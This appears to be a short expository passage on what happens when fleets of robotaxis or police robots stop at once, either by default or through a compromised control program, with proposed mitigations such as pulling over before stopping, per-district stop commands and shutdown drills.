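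If nobody can take over, the usual safe default is to stop. A tow truck can remove one stopped robotaxi, but a thousand stopped at once could block the roads that the tow trucks need, as the smaller stoppage in Wuhan suggests. A city with twenty tow trucks, each clearing two cars an hour, would need at least 25 hours to remove them all.

Stopping a car whenever its two driving programs disagree also gives an attacker an easier target. Someone who controls either program can stop the car, and someone who controls that program in every car can stop the fleet. Making the cars less sensitive to disagreement would reduce this danger but let more real faults through.

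A better default for a car is to leave the traffic lane before it stops. A small separate program, with its own sensors and no remote updates, could steer the car to the side of the road at low speed. This would make each car more expensive and wouldn't help where the roadside has no space. The company could also give each district its own stop command and password, so that someone who steals one password can stop fifty cars instead of a thousand.

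With other machines, the main danger may be losing the service they provide. A police robot that sits down during a riot doesn't block anyone's way, but if a thousand do so in a city with few human officers, too few people are left to protect the public. Before replacing its human officers, the city could switch off all the robots in one district for a night and see whether the officers who would remain could answer every emergency call.
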